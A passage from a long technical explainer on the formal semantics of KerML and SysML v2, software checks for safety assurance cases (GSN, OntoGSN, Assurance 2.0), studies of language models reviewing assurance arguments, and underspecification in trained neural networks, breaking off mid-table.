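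This treatment lets KerML's designers use the same relations for objects and behaviours. A car, a journey and a single act of braking are all occurrences, and one occurrence can happen before or during another. UML has three overlapping notations for behaviour (state machines, sequence diagrams and activity diagrams), each with its own execution rules, whereas KerML has one account of behaviour. Engineers can also specialise behaviours just as they specialise parts. If emergency braking is defined as a kind of braking, everything the model requires of braking also applies to emergency braking.

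The whiteboard drawing of the braking system left open whether the radar works before the detector or alongside it. In SysML v2 an engineer can settle this with the word `then`:

```
action def WatchRoad {
    action trackObjects;
    then action classifyImage;
}
```

This definition classifies completed histories. A history fits if tracking runs from 0 to 50 milliseconds and classification runs from 50 to 90, but it would not fit if classification started at 30 milliseconds. The definition does not make a computer start either action. A history in which a technician tracked the objects on Monday and classified the image on Tuesday would also fit.

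Conrad Bock of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of KerML's main authors, regards this kind of check as the main purpose of the semantics. According to sim4edu's *Chapter 8. Semantics*, he wants engineers to be able to test whether a finished record of behaviour conforms to a model, without the model prescribing how to produce the record. This allows one model to cover many implementations. The disadvantage is that two simulators can run the same model differently and both be right.

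The formal definitions do not always give `then` its intended meaning. KerML represents an ordering as a connector whose links join an earlier occurrence to a later one. According to an issue open in OMG's *Kernel Modeling Language* tracker since April 2023, an example of such a connector in the specification does not restrict the number of links, so the two occurrences "are not required to happen in any particular order". Another open issue is titled "Invariants only hold when evaluated". An asserted constraint is an invariant, so if the title is accurate, the value of `imminent` could be wrong whenever nothing evaluates the constraint.

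### Criticisms of the semantics

Almeida, Ferreira Pires, Guizzardi and Wagner examined these choices in the 2024 conference paper *An Analysis of the Semantic Foundation of KerML and SysML v2*. The semantics chapter of sim4edu's book reproduces part of the paper and adds objections.

One objection is that only the core layer has a formal semantics in the logician's sense. Structures, behaviours and connectors get their meaning from the library. OMG answers that the library consists of KerML models, which tools can reduce to the core. This is sound in principle, but it makes the meaning of every SysML v2 model depend on the library being correct and complete. KerML's open issues include "Some types not given any semantics" and "TransferBefore is unsatisfiable". `TransferBefore` is the library's type for handing something over before the receiver starts work, as when a camera delivers an image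 before the detector begins. If the second issue is correct, no system can satisfy a model that uses this type.

The chapter's most consequential objection is that KerML 1 does not define a satisfaction relation, which would specify when an interpretation makes a formula true. KerML's rules determine which interpretations suit a model, but engineers also want to know whether other statements follow from the model, such as "no unguarded detector ever controls the brakes". A statement follows from a model if it is true in every interpretation the model allows. Without a definition of "true in an interpretation", there is no official answer to whether a statement follows from a model or whether a set of constraints is consistent.

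The chapter gives the missing definition for a fragment it calls Simple KerML. The formula `Detector(x)` is true if the thing that *x* stands for is in the extension of `Detector`. A comparison such as `x.distance < 20.0` is true if the distance recorded for *x* at that time is less than 20. The usual logical rules for "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" extend this to longer formulas. The definition only covers comparisons between stored or literal values, so the braking system's constraint, which multiplies the closing speed by two, would need a rule for arithmetic as well.

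Simple KerML also removes the odd-looking extensions. At any given time, `Monitor` stands for {m1}, and `guardedBy` is a function that assigns {m1} to d1 and the empty set to d2. The function must give each detector at least the minimum number of monitors, so this version does catch an unguarded detector when the engineer has written `[1]`. However, Simple KerML bans ordered lists, duplicate values and features of features, so it could not represent the sequence of three detector reports or the threshold of a guarding relation.

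The critics think the official version has lost much of the intuitive appeal of ordinary logical semantics, because the extension of a classifier is no longer a set of things. OMG's specification partly addresses this with its "minimal interpretation", which drops any sequence that ends in a shorter one already in the set. For `Monitor`, it drops (d1, p1, m1) and keeps (m1). Tool developers therefore need to know which of the two interpretations each rule uses.

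Other objections concern time. sim4edu's *Appendix C. Do Objects Persist or Happen over Time?* points out that people do not normally think of Mount Everest as something that happens. That is a weak argument against a technical definition. The chapter on semantics raises the more practical problem that every occurrence in KerML has a final snapshot, and it is unclear how a car still on the road could have one.

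KerML also has no general concept of an event, and sim4edu's *Part II. The Kernel Modeling Language (KerML)* criticizes it for ignoring the difference between continuous and discrete change. In a braking system, the distance to the pedestrian shrinks continuously, as a differential equation would describe, while the command to brake arrives at an instant. Engineers can write constraints about either, but the language does not mark a change as continuous or discrete, and a simulator has to treat the two differently.

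### Errors in the drafts and in the standard

Programs can check the definition of a formal modelling language for contradictions. The openCAESAR project, which develops tools for OML, translated 2023 drafts of the KerML and SysML v2 metamodels into OML and ran a reasoner on them. It found one unsatisfiable metaclass (a kind of model element that cannot have any instances) in KerML and two in SysML v2.

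The two in SysML v2 were `CaseUsage` and `RequirementUsage`. Every requirement that an engineer writes as a usage, including `brakeInTime`, is an instance of `RequirementUsage`, so under the draft's own definitions no such requirement could exist. The cause was a single reference in the definition of a requirement's subject, which in the example is the braking system. The draft defined the subject as a special case of the parameters of a `Behavior`. Only a `Behavior` can have those parameters, but a requirement usage is a `Step`, which is a different metaclass.

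The contradiction also depended on how OML closes a model. The draft did not state that a requirement usage could not be a `Behavior`, but OML's tools add such a statement automatically when two classes have no common subclass. Without it, the reasoner would have found no contradiction and would have inferred that every requirement usage is also a `Behavior`.

openCAESAR called both errors simple oversights, hard to detect and easy to fix, and proposed that the subject refer to the parameters of a `Step` instead. Its report does not record whether OMG made the change, so it leaves open whether the published standard still contains the error. OMG did correct other mistakes in the formal semantics before publication. OMG's *Kernel Modeling Language* issue list shows that the fourth beta version fixed the definition of an interpretation, which an earlier draft had described as having two parts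 when it had three.

OMG formally approved SysML 2.0 and KerML 1.0 in June 2025 (OMG, *SST AIAA Award*) and announced their final adoption on 21 July. These are still the current versions, although OMG's *Kernel Modeling Language* (2025) and its SysML counterpart now offer documents with numbers from March 2026. A separate part of the SysML standard covers converting v1 models to v2. ISO has registered SysML 2.0 as a draft international standard, which would replace its 2017 edition of SysML.

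OMG is still revising KerML. At the start of November 2026, its *Kernel Modeling Language* tracker listed 125 open issues. Many are misspellings and misplaced brackets, but some affect what a model means. OMG had deferred several of those, including the unsatisfiable `TransferBefore`, while it finished version 1.0.

Several recent reports came from people who had built software on the standard or checked it with a program. In October 2026 Geoffrey Tullener of Diversitas Systems Engineering reported a rule whose condition can never hold, because it treats a collection of elements as if it were true or false. The rule is meant to classify features such as `distance` as data values. OMG's reference implementation already behaves as intended, so engineers who use it would not notice the error. In the same month Ethan Lew of P-1 AI found that the library's definition of vector subtraction wraps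 its result twice. Subtracting (3, 5) from (1, 2) should give (−2, −3), but the definition gives a vector whose only element is another vector.

No one could have proved such mistakes from an ambiguous drawing. But the open issues give engineers who rely on the formal meaning today a reason to check how their tool interprets a construct.

### What verification needs beyond the language

Checking that a design meets `brakeInTime` requires a program that can work out what follows from a model. KerML does not include one, so engineers have to translate the model into the input language of an existing solver or model checker.

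An SMT solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true together, or proves that there are none. ("SMT" stands for satisfiability modulo theories; the theories cover things such as arithmetic.) To find out whether a model guarantees a requirement, the engineer gives the solver the model's constraints together with the opposite of the requirement. For the braking system this amounts to three formulas:

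```
imminent = (distance < 2 * closingSpeed)
imminent = true
braking = false
```

The solver could return a counterexample with a distance of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, because no constraint in the listing connects an imminent collision to the brakes. If the engineer adds `assert constraint { braking == imminent }`, the formulas contradict one another, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists, which means the requirement follows from the model. Researchers at NIST have applied SMT solvers to SysML behaviour models to check whether a model allows any execution at all.

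A model checker explores the states that a system can reach, so its input must define which steps are possible in each state. KerML leaves this open by design. Whoever translates the model for the checker has to decide, for example, whether `classifyImage` starts immediately after `trackObjects` or may wait. A requirement to brake within half a second might hold under one decision and fail under the other. The result therefore depends on the translation as well as the model, just as openCAESAR's contradictions depended on a statement that its tools had added.

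The result also depends on which constraints engineers assert. In a more realistic design, the car brakes only if a collision is imminent and the detector reports a pedestrian. The solver then finds a counterexample in which a pedestrian is in front of the car and the detector reports nothing. An engineer could remove this counterexample by asserting that the detector reports every pedestrian. The solver would then confirm the requirement without checking that assertion against any images.

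## What can assurance case tools check?

The solver confirmed the braking requirement only after an engineer asserted that the detector reports every pedestrian. An assurance case gives the reasons for believing such an assertion. Programs can check how those reasons fit together, but stronger checks require engineers to write more of the argument in a form a program can process.

### Goals, strategies and solutions

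Engineers write assurance cases as prose, tables or diagrams. GSN is the most widely used of the graphical notations, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. It has six core elements:

- A goal is a claim, which is either true or false.
- A strategy explains how the goals below it support the goal above it.
- A solution points to an item of evidence.
- A context element describes the setting in which a claim applies.
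- An assumption is a statement that the argument takes for granted.
- A justification gives the reason for choosing a goal or a strategy.

GSN also has two kinds of link. "Supported by" runs from a goal or strategy to whatever backs it. "In context of" attaches a context element, assumption or justification. A small argument for the braking system, written as text, might look like this:

```
G-brake     Goal: The car brakes whenever a collision with a
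            pedestrian is imminent.
            in context of C-road; supported by S-parts
C-road      Context: Rural road, clear daylight, up to 70 km/h,
            at most one pedestrian.
S-parts     Strategy: Argue that each part needed for braking works.
            in context of J-chain; supported by G-radar, G-detector
J-chain     Justification: The detector runs only after the radar has
            found something, so neither can replace the other.
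G-radar     Goal: The radar channel finds every pedestrian ahead.
G-detector  Goal: The pedestrian detector misses at most 7% of
            pedestrians within 50 metres.
            in context of A-images; supported by Sn-report
A-images    Assumption: The test images resemble those from the
            car's camera.
Sn-report   Solution: Test report on the detector, dated 3 March.
```

The argument contains several deliberate faults, and each check below finds different ones.

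Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a graphical notation named after its three kinds of element. In CAE, `G-detector` would be a claim and `Sn-report` a piece of evidence, with an argument between them to explain why a test on these images is enough. In the GSN version, the goal links directly to the solution. An engineer could attach a justification to the goal, but GSN does not require one.

OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) defines the elements of an assurance case separately from any way of drawing them, so that tools with different notations can exchange cases. Its core concepts are claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Tools also have their own formats, so the developers of OntoGSN, a machine-readable version of GSN, had to write a separate converter for files from ASCE, a commercial editor that many assurance engineers use.

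### Legal links and missing support

The weakest check concerns the links alone. Ewen Denney and colleagues, who develop the assurance toolkit AdvoCATE at NASA, published a formal syntax for GSN with rules such as this one:

(n → m) ∧ [l(n) = g] ⇒ l(m) ∈ {s, e, a, j, c}

Under one published rule, a goal may link only to a strategy, an item of evidence, an assumption, a justification or a context element. Every link in the small argument follows this rule. If an engineer deleted `S-parts` and linked `G-brake` directly to `G-detector`, the new link would break the rule, because both elements are goals. But the GSN standard explicitly allows one goal to support another, as Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. A tool that applied the published rule would therefore report a fault in a correct argument.

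A tool can also look for goals that nothing supports. OntoGSN does this with queries in SPARQL, the query language for the kind of data that OWL and SHACL work on. A simple version is:

```
SELECT ?goal WHERE {
  ?goal a gsn:Goal .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?goal gsn:supportedBy ?support }
}
```

For the small argument, the query returns `G-radar`. Like a SHACL check, it uses closed-world semantics. The query would no longer return `G-radar` if an engineer linked that goal to any solution, including the report on the detector.

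Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) built the ontology in *OntoGSN* by translating the third version of the GSN standard sentence by sentence. They turned concepts and relations into OWL classes and properties, and sentences with "must" or "should" into if-then rules in SWRL, the rule language that OML also uses. They went through the standard three times and recorded the reason for each translation in a table so that reviewers could challenge it. The ontology has 468 OWL assertions and 58 rules.

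Some of the rules propagate invalidity. If an assumption is not valid, every element in its context also becomes not valid. For example, if someone finds that the camera in the real car produces much darker images than the simulator and marks `A-images` as not valid, the rule marks `G-detector` as not valid too. Restoring the assumption does not make the goal valid, since the goal could still fail for other reasons.

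To decide what the queries should cover, Momcilovic and colleagues wrote fifteen questions for three imagined users: an assurance engineer, an expert on the system and an auditor. The questions include which solutions do not refer to any file or document, and which goals a particular objection affects. They translated all fifteen into queries, loaded a sample case into a reasoner and found no contradictions. A scanner for common ontology mistakes found missing declarations, most of which they fixed. Ontology engineers and subject experts commented on the ontology's quality and usability, and the group that maintains GSN expressed interest in it. Momcilovic and colleagues also demonstrated the ontology on an argument about a language model's resistance to hostile prompts.

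This evaluation shows that the ontology is consistent and can answer the questions its designers chose. It does not measure whether engineers find more faults using the ontology than by reading the diagram. OntoGSN does not check the text inside an element. If `G-detector` read "The detector is blue", every query and rule would give the same result.

### Tracing claims to the design

If the team replaces the detector, someone has to find every claim that depends on it. This requires links between the argument and a model of the system. The NASA paper *Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* (2020) describes how AdvoCATE's developers added these links.

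AdvoCATE keeps several models alongside the argument: a log of hazards, a table of requirements, a breakdown of the system into components, diagrams of how accidents could unfold, and a record of the evidence. The extension maps their contents into an ontology. For example, each physical part becomes an instance of the concept `Component`. Engineers can also add their own concepts. The developers wrote their own ontology and query languages because these were easier to connect to the existing models than OWL and SPARQL.

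Their example is an underwater vehicle that a controller trained by reinforcement learning helps to steer. One query finds every goal that mentions this controller and has verification evidence somewhere below it. Adapted to the braking system, it would read:

```
ArgumentNode such that type = goal
and description = "*detector*" and
eventually SupportedBy some (ArgumentNode
such that type = solution and
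some relatedEvidence.type = verification)
```

The word "eventually" makes the query follow chains of links of any length. The query returns `G-detector` if the evidence record classes the test report as verification. It does not return `G-brake`, which depends on the detector just as much but does not contain the word "detector". It would also miss a goal about "the pedestrian recogniser".

The paper's second query avoids this weakness by using recorded relations instead of words. It returns the requirements on the vehicle's planner that exist to mitigate fin hazards involving a starboard fin stuck open or a port fin that has come off. It can follow a chain from a damaged fin, through a hazard, to a requirement on software elsewhere in the vehicle. For the braking system, a similar query could find the requirements on the monitor that exist because of hazards in the detector. Engineers must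 first record all these relations, and the query cannot find any that they forgot.

The paper presents the extension as a vision and work in progress, with examples but no user trials. The extension's developers also planned to generate parts of the argument from the models and to keep the argument and models consistent when either changed. They argued that an ontology could offer the advantages of formality without making an assurance case harder to read, since the argument stays in ordinary language.

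### Evidence that has gone out of date

Suppose the team retrains the detector on 1 June. The 3 March report then describes weights that are no longer in the car. The argument's links are still legal, `G-detector` still has support, and the traceability query still returns it.

OntoGSN includes a query for solutions that are more than 180 days old, but age doesn't show whether the system has changed since the evidence was produced. On 15 June the report is 104 days old, so the query returns nothing, even though the change to the detector made the report out of date two weeks earlier. If the team had not changed the detector, the query would have flagged the report unnecessarily in September.

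A more useful check compares the version in the report with the version in the car:

```
SELECT ?solution WHERE {
  ?solution ex:testedWeights ?old .
  ex:detector ex:currentWeights ?new .
  FILTER ( ?old != ?new )
}
```

The two properties that begin with `ex:` are not part of GSN, so the team would have to define them and update the second one after every training run, ideally with a program. The query would then return `Sn-report` on 1 June, but the team would still have to repeat the test to find out whether the new detector misses more pedestrians than the old one.

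### Does the conclusion follow?

None of these checks examines the reasoning. To check whether `G-brake` follows from the goals below it, a program needs the argument in a logical form. One option is a logic program, which consists of facts and if-then rules:

```
car_brakes      :- radar_works, detector_works.
detector_works  :- test_report_passed.
test_report_passed.
```

The first line means that the car brakes if the radar and the detector work. A goal-directed program starts from `car_brakes` and works backwards. It finds support for `detector_works` in the test report but none for `radar_works`, so it cannot establish the top claim. If an engineer adds `radar_works.` as a fact, the program accepts the whole argument.

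The argument is flawed because it never mentions the brake controller, and because a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians does not ensure that the car brakes *whenever* a collision is imminent. The program misses both faults because the engineer stated the first line as a rule, and because `detector_works` is only a name. If the engineer wrote the contents of the goals in logic, a solver could return a counterexample, such as a pedestrian 15 metres ahead whom the detector misses. A validity check therefore finds more faults when engineers formalise more of what their claims mean.

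A proof assistant allows this. It is a program in which people write definitions and proofs, and it checks every step. In papers from 2010 and 2013 that Graydon discusses, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, proposed writing as much as possible of a safety argument in this form. Reviewers would read the supporting documents and add a premise as an axiom once they accepted it. They could also remove a premise to see where the proof fails. In the small argument, removing the test report would leave both `G-detector` and `G-brake` unproven, showing that both depend on it. Graydon answers that a reader of a GSN diagram can learn the same thing by following the links upwards.

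Denney and colleagues generated safety arguments from finished proofs. In 2009 they hoped to produce a comprehensive safety case for a program, but found that converting the proofs directly gave far too much detail. By 2012 they generated only the fragments about whether source code matched its specification, and combined them with handwritten arguments about the rest of the system.

Some of the reasoning in a safety argument cannot be proved because it is inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. A typical argument is that the engineers searched for hazards adequately and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all hazards. An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would refute this conclusion. Changing the first premise to "the engineers found all hazards" makes the argument deductive, but it is then uncertain whether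 that premise is true.

### Assurance 2.0

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield think that moving the doubt into the premises is an advantage. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the steps between claims should be deductive, so that any remaining doubt concerns the evidence or the stated premises. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, treat an argument as either sound or unsound. To be sound, its steps must be logically valid, and the evidence for each lowest claim must be strong enough for reviewers to accept the claim as true. They aim for indefeasibility, which means confidence that no further information would overturn the conclusion.

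A sound argument can still rest on something its writers overlooked, so engineers also have to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. One defeater for `Sn-report` would be "All the test images came from a simulator". The engineers record it and then answer it, change the argument, or accept the remaining risk openly. Later reviewers can then see which objections the team considered.

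*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) cites work by Murugesan and colleagues that automates part of the analysis with goal-directed logic programming, the technique in the braking example. Such a program can detect that a claim is unsupported or undermined by a defeater only to the extent that the rules and facts represent the argument correctly.

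Soundness does not distinguish between stronger and weaker acceptable arguments, but industry often needs to. Rushby (2017) gives the example of DO-178C, a standard for aviation software. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level on his list. If the 71 make a compelling case, the 26 must make a weaker one, and engineers would like to know how much weaker. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them and found cases in which the methods gave implausible results.

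Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method that they say avoids those counterexamples. It uses elementary tools such as Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability that several claims are all true without any assumption about how they are related. For two claims A and B:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If reviewers are 95% confident in `G-detector` and 90% confident in `G-radar`, the probability that both are true is between 85% and 90%. With ten claims at 95% each, the lower bound drops to 50%, so an argument with many well-supported parts can still provide little guaranteed confidence in the whole. The reviewers' percentages are judgements, and any errors in them carry over into the result. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation as an additional tool, mainly for comparing cost with confidence,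 and keep soundness and the search for defeaters as the main criteria.

### The dispute over formal arguments

Graydon's 2015 paper examines whether formally checking arguments solves a problem engineers actually have. It surveys twenty papers that propose formalising safety, security or similar arguments. Six of them claim or imply that mechanical checking justifies more confidence in the conclusion, and none supplies substantial evidence of a benefit.

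The objection rests on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a fault in an argument's form, such as using the conclusion as a premise, and can be detected even if every term is replaced with a meaningless symbol. An informal fallacy depends on what the terms mean. Graydon gives an example in a short logic program about a fictional company, Desert Bank. The program states that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, from which it follows that Desert Bank is next to a river. The inference is valid, but "bank" means different things in the two premises.

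Only one of the twenty papers tried to show that mechanical checking would catch common mistakes. It cited a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who had looked for fallacies in three real safety arguments. Their counts, with invented examples from the braking system, were:

| Fallacy | Instances | How it might look in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The detector is accurate because it processes an image in time |
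| Fallacious use of language | 10 | "Pedestrian" includes children in the goal but not in the test report |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The case leaves out a test that the detector failed |
| Red herring | 5 | The case describes the radar supplier's long history |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The detector recognised the figures in the test, so it recognises everyone |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The detector sees the pedestrian, so the car stops in time |
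| Fallacy of composition | 2 | Each part passed its own test, so the whole system works |

None of the seven kinds is strictly formal. A proof checker would stop an engineer from drawing a wrong conclusion by faulty deduction, but the engineer could still state the bad inference as a rule, like the first line of the logic program above. In most of the other cases, the fault would become a false premise, which the checker would accept.

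Rushby argued for formal checking because reviewers have limited time and attention. If a program checks the logic, "the precious resource of expert human review" can go to questions that need it, such as whether the test images resemble the road. Theorem provers had also found subtle flaws in his own proofs, which gave him some evidence that people overlook logical errors. But he accepted that the value of checking depends on how often real safety cases are unsound, and Graydon credits him as the only researcher in the survey to have said so openly. Rushby called for experiments to find out how common unsound cases are.

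Graydon doubts that reviewers can leave the formal part of an argument to tools. Suppose a software argument cites a task's running time, which engineers measured on the assumption that nothing ever interrupts the task. That measurement may be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another. A reviewer who sees only the premise cannot tell whether it suits the claim it supports, so reviewers still have to read the formal part. Fewer people may then be able to review the argument, since managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors have not necessarily learned formal logic. In a related project on security arguments, some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal one.

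The available counts support Graydon's view of which mistakes are common, but they are weak evidence that formal mistakes are rare. They cover only three arguments, and people found the fallacies by reading. Two reviewers of the same material each missed some fallacies that the other had flagged. If people also tend to miss formal fallacies, those would be absent from the table. Graydon says that nobody knows how reliably people spot formal fallacies, and proposes an experiment in which one group looks only for informal fallacies and another looks for both kinds. Researchers would compare the groups' times and count the formal fallacies that the second group misses. Further tests would measure how long formalisation takes and how well people in different professions understand the result.

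The braking example suggests that formalising an argument can help even when it catches no formal fallacy. To make the argument valid, an engineer has to write down a premise such as "a detector that misses at most 7% of pedestrians ensures that the car always brakes", which is obviously false once stated. The diagram did not require anyone to state this premise, so a reviewer could overlook it. But a careful reviewer could also ask for the missing premise in plain English, and no experiment has compared the two approaches.

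### Language models as reviewers and authors

OntoGSN and proof checkers cannot interpret the ordinary language inside GSN elements. Large language models can process it, so they might detect informal fallacies, but they also make kinds of errors that a query does not.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. They took five published GSN cases, for an infusion pump, a messaging server and three driving systems, and used one as a worked example. Each model reviewed the other four cases against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism.

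The models received one of three kinds of prompt. The first contained a description of GSN and the criterion. The second added step-by-step instructions with a fixed notation for reporting each issue and a suggested repair. The third also included the worked example. With five repetitions of everything, this produced 960 reviews. A member of the team then scored each review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages over all three measures were:

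| Model | Description only | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Detailed instructions helped every model, and adding an example made little further difference. The average scores make the reviews look more useful than they were, because the models did much better on informativeness than on usefulness. With steps and an example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1.2 for informativeness and 2.7 for usefulness, where lower is better. The reviews often flagged documents as missing because the case mentioned them but the researchers had not supplied them, which doesn't help an engineer who has those documents.

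The infusion pump case shows how uneven the reviews were. It contains two different goals labelled G3, only one of which has support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the unsupported goal had no evidence and suggested what to add, while Gemini reported that both goals lacked evidence. GPT-4.1 listed all the duplicated labels in one review, but no model did this consistently across the experiment. A short query would find every duplicated label and unsupported goal each time, so engineers have little reason to use a language model for either task.

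The models also marked each case for quality. Their average marks were similar, mostly close to the middle of the scale, but they rarely agreed about a particular case. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the twelve combinations of criterion and prompt, and nine of the values were negative.

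The study had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so it could not calculate how many the models missed. One co-author did the scoring after working out guidelines with a colleague. The cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements each, whereas the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models may well do better, but these results cannot show by how much.

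Ikhwantri and Marijan compared 217 assurance cases that GPT-4o had generated in earlier projects with human-written cases for the same systems. They matched each human-written element to the most similar generated one and compared the links between matched elements. In the larger of the two collections, the matching covered 75% of the human-written elements, and the links had an F1 score of 0.50. (F1 combines the share of generated links that are right with the share of human links that the model reproduced; 1 is perfect.) In the smaller collection, the figures were 99% and 0.18. They conclude that the model captures the content of a case more reliably than its structure.

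The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. As the paper defines it, the matching sets no minimum similarity, so an element can count as recovered even if it is matched to one with a quite different meaning. The percentages are close to what the element counts alone would produce. In the larger collection, the generated cases had 17 elements on average and the human ones 24, a ratio of 71%. In the smaller one, the generated cases had more elements than the human ones, so nearly every human element could be matched. The average text similarity was only about 0.1 in the larger collection and 0.04 in the smaller, on a scale where 1 means identical. The earlier projects had published only the text of the elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add the links afterwards, and the low scores for links may partly reflect this second step.

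They also trained a neural network to tell human-written cases from generated ones, and it reached an F1 score of 0.94. Such a network could flag generated arguments for closer inspection. But an argument can be recognisably machine-generated and still be correct, and the researchers present the network as a diagnostic aid, not a measure of quality.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a review by two NASA researchers, found fourteen earlier works, eight of which described tests of whether using LLMs this way was effective. Some tests asked a model about notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them does not show that a model can argue for the safety of an aircraft. Others asked a model to reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters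 of 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters on the human list. The examples in such tests predated the models' training cut-offs, so the models may have been repeating published text. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had shown LLMs to be effective for full safety arguments in any field.

They worry more about the people who would supervise the models. Checking a fluent draft is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody has measured how well engineers do it. Most of the work in an assurance case is thinking, which engineers still have to do when a model saves them typing, but a draft that looks finished may tempt them to do less of it. They also suggest comparing language models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

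In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk on whether AI would do any better, Bloomfield (2025) says that people may produce good cases because they struggle, or in spite of it. If writing the argument is how engineers discover that the radar goal has no support, having a model write it removes part of the benefit. If the effort is mostly wasted, automation could free them to examine the evidence, as Rushby hoped formal checking would. Bloomfield expects the burden of proof to shift, so that engineers, who now have to justify using AI for this work, may one day have to justify not using it.

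## Why does a system's structure say so little about a learned component's behaviour?

Engineers cannot work out the pedestrian detector's accuracy from the system model, so the safety argument for the braking system needs a test report on the detector. The model can record the detector's connections and even the layers of its neural network, but a network with those layers can compute many different functions.

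A network's architecture (its units, layers and connections) determines which functions it can compute, and training selects one of them by setting the weights. A structural model describes the architecture but not the weights, so it can only be used to prove properties shared by every network with that architecture. Some networks with a detector's architecture recognise children and others don't, so no solver could derive from the architecture that this detector does.

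### One diagram, two functions

The smallest neural network is a single unit that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose such a unit decides when the car brakes. The input x1 is 1 when the radar tracks an object in the car's path, and x2 is 1 when the detector reports a pedestrian.

| x1 (radar) | x2 (detector) | Sum | Output at threshold 1.5 | Output at threshold 0.5 |
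|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At 1.5 the unit computes "and", so the car brakes only when the radar and the detector agree. At 0.5 it computes "or", so the car also brakes for a bollard that the radar tracks. Both units have the same diagram, with two arrows into a box and one arrow out. They also fit the same SysML v2 definition:

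```
part def BrakeUnit {
    attribute x1 : Integer;
    attribute x2 : Integer;
    attribute threshold : Real;
    attribute output : Boolean;
    assert constraint { output == (x1 + x2 > threshold) }
}
```

An engineer could exclude the "or" unit by writing `threshold : Real = 1.5`. That works here because a single number determines the unit's behaviour and a reader can see how.

The architecture does exclude some functions. Suppose training also sets weights w1 and w2, by which the unit multiplies its inputs before adding them. The unit can then compute 14 of the 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs, but it cannot compute "exactly one of the two", which would be a useful warning that the sensors disagree. To output 1 when only one input is on, the unit needs w1 > t and w2 > t, where t is the threshold. To output 0 when both are off, it needs t ≥ 0. But then w1 + w2 > 2t ≥ t, so the unit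 also outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

A system's structure can only rule behaviour out, though this can matter for safety. A detector that receives one image at a time cannot use a pedestrian's movement, whatever its weights, and a component with no path to the brakes cannot apply them. But the structure doesn't show that a detector finds the pedestrians it should.

### What else determines the behaviour

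The architecture is one of several things that determine what a learned component does. The table lists others and shows what a model made only of parts, ports and connections would record about each. The last three rows apply to language models.

| What affects behaviour | Example | What the structural model records |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the images include children | Nothing |
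| Training procedure | How heavily training penalises a missed pedestrian | Nothing |
| Random seed | The weights from which training starts | Nothing |
| Later fine-tuning | Further training on images from a new camera | Nothing |
| Prompt | Standing instructions to a customer-service assistant | The port where text enters |
| Retrieved context | A manual that the system looks up before answering | The document store and its connection |
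| Available tools | A program that sends email | The tool and its connection |

Engineers can add these facts as tags, but a reader cannot tell from a tag that names a data set which function training produced from it.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

Suppose the braking unit learns its threshold from recorded drives on which the radar and the detector always agreed. The recordings contain only the first and last rows of the truth table, so thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 both fit every example and pass any test that uses more recordings of the same kind. The two thresholds give different results only when the sensors disagree, which first happens on the road when the radar tracks a bollard.

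D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. They write F for the family of functions. Training looks for a member f with a low expected loss on data from a source P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is an input such as an image, Y is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for the answer f gives. The training process is underspecified if it could return many functions in F that do about equally well on new data from P. When those functions behave differently on other data, the usual test cannot show which kind training has returned.

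To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, digitally altered versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
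|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
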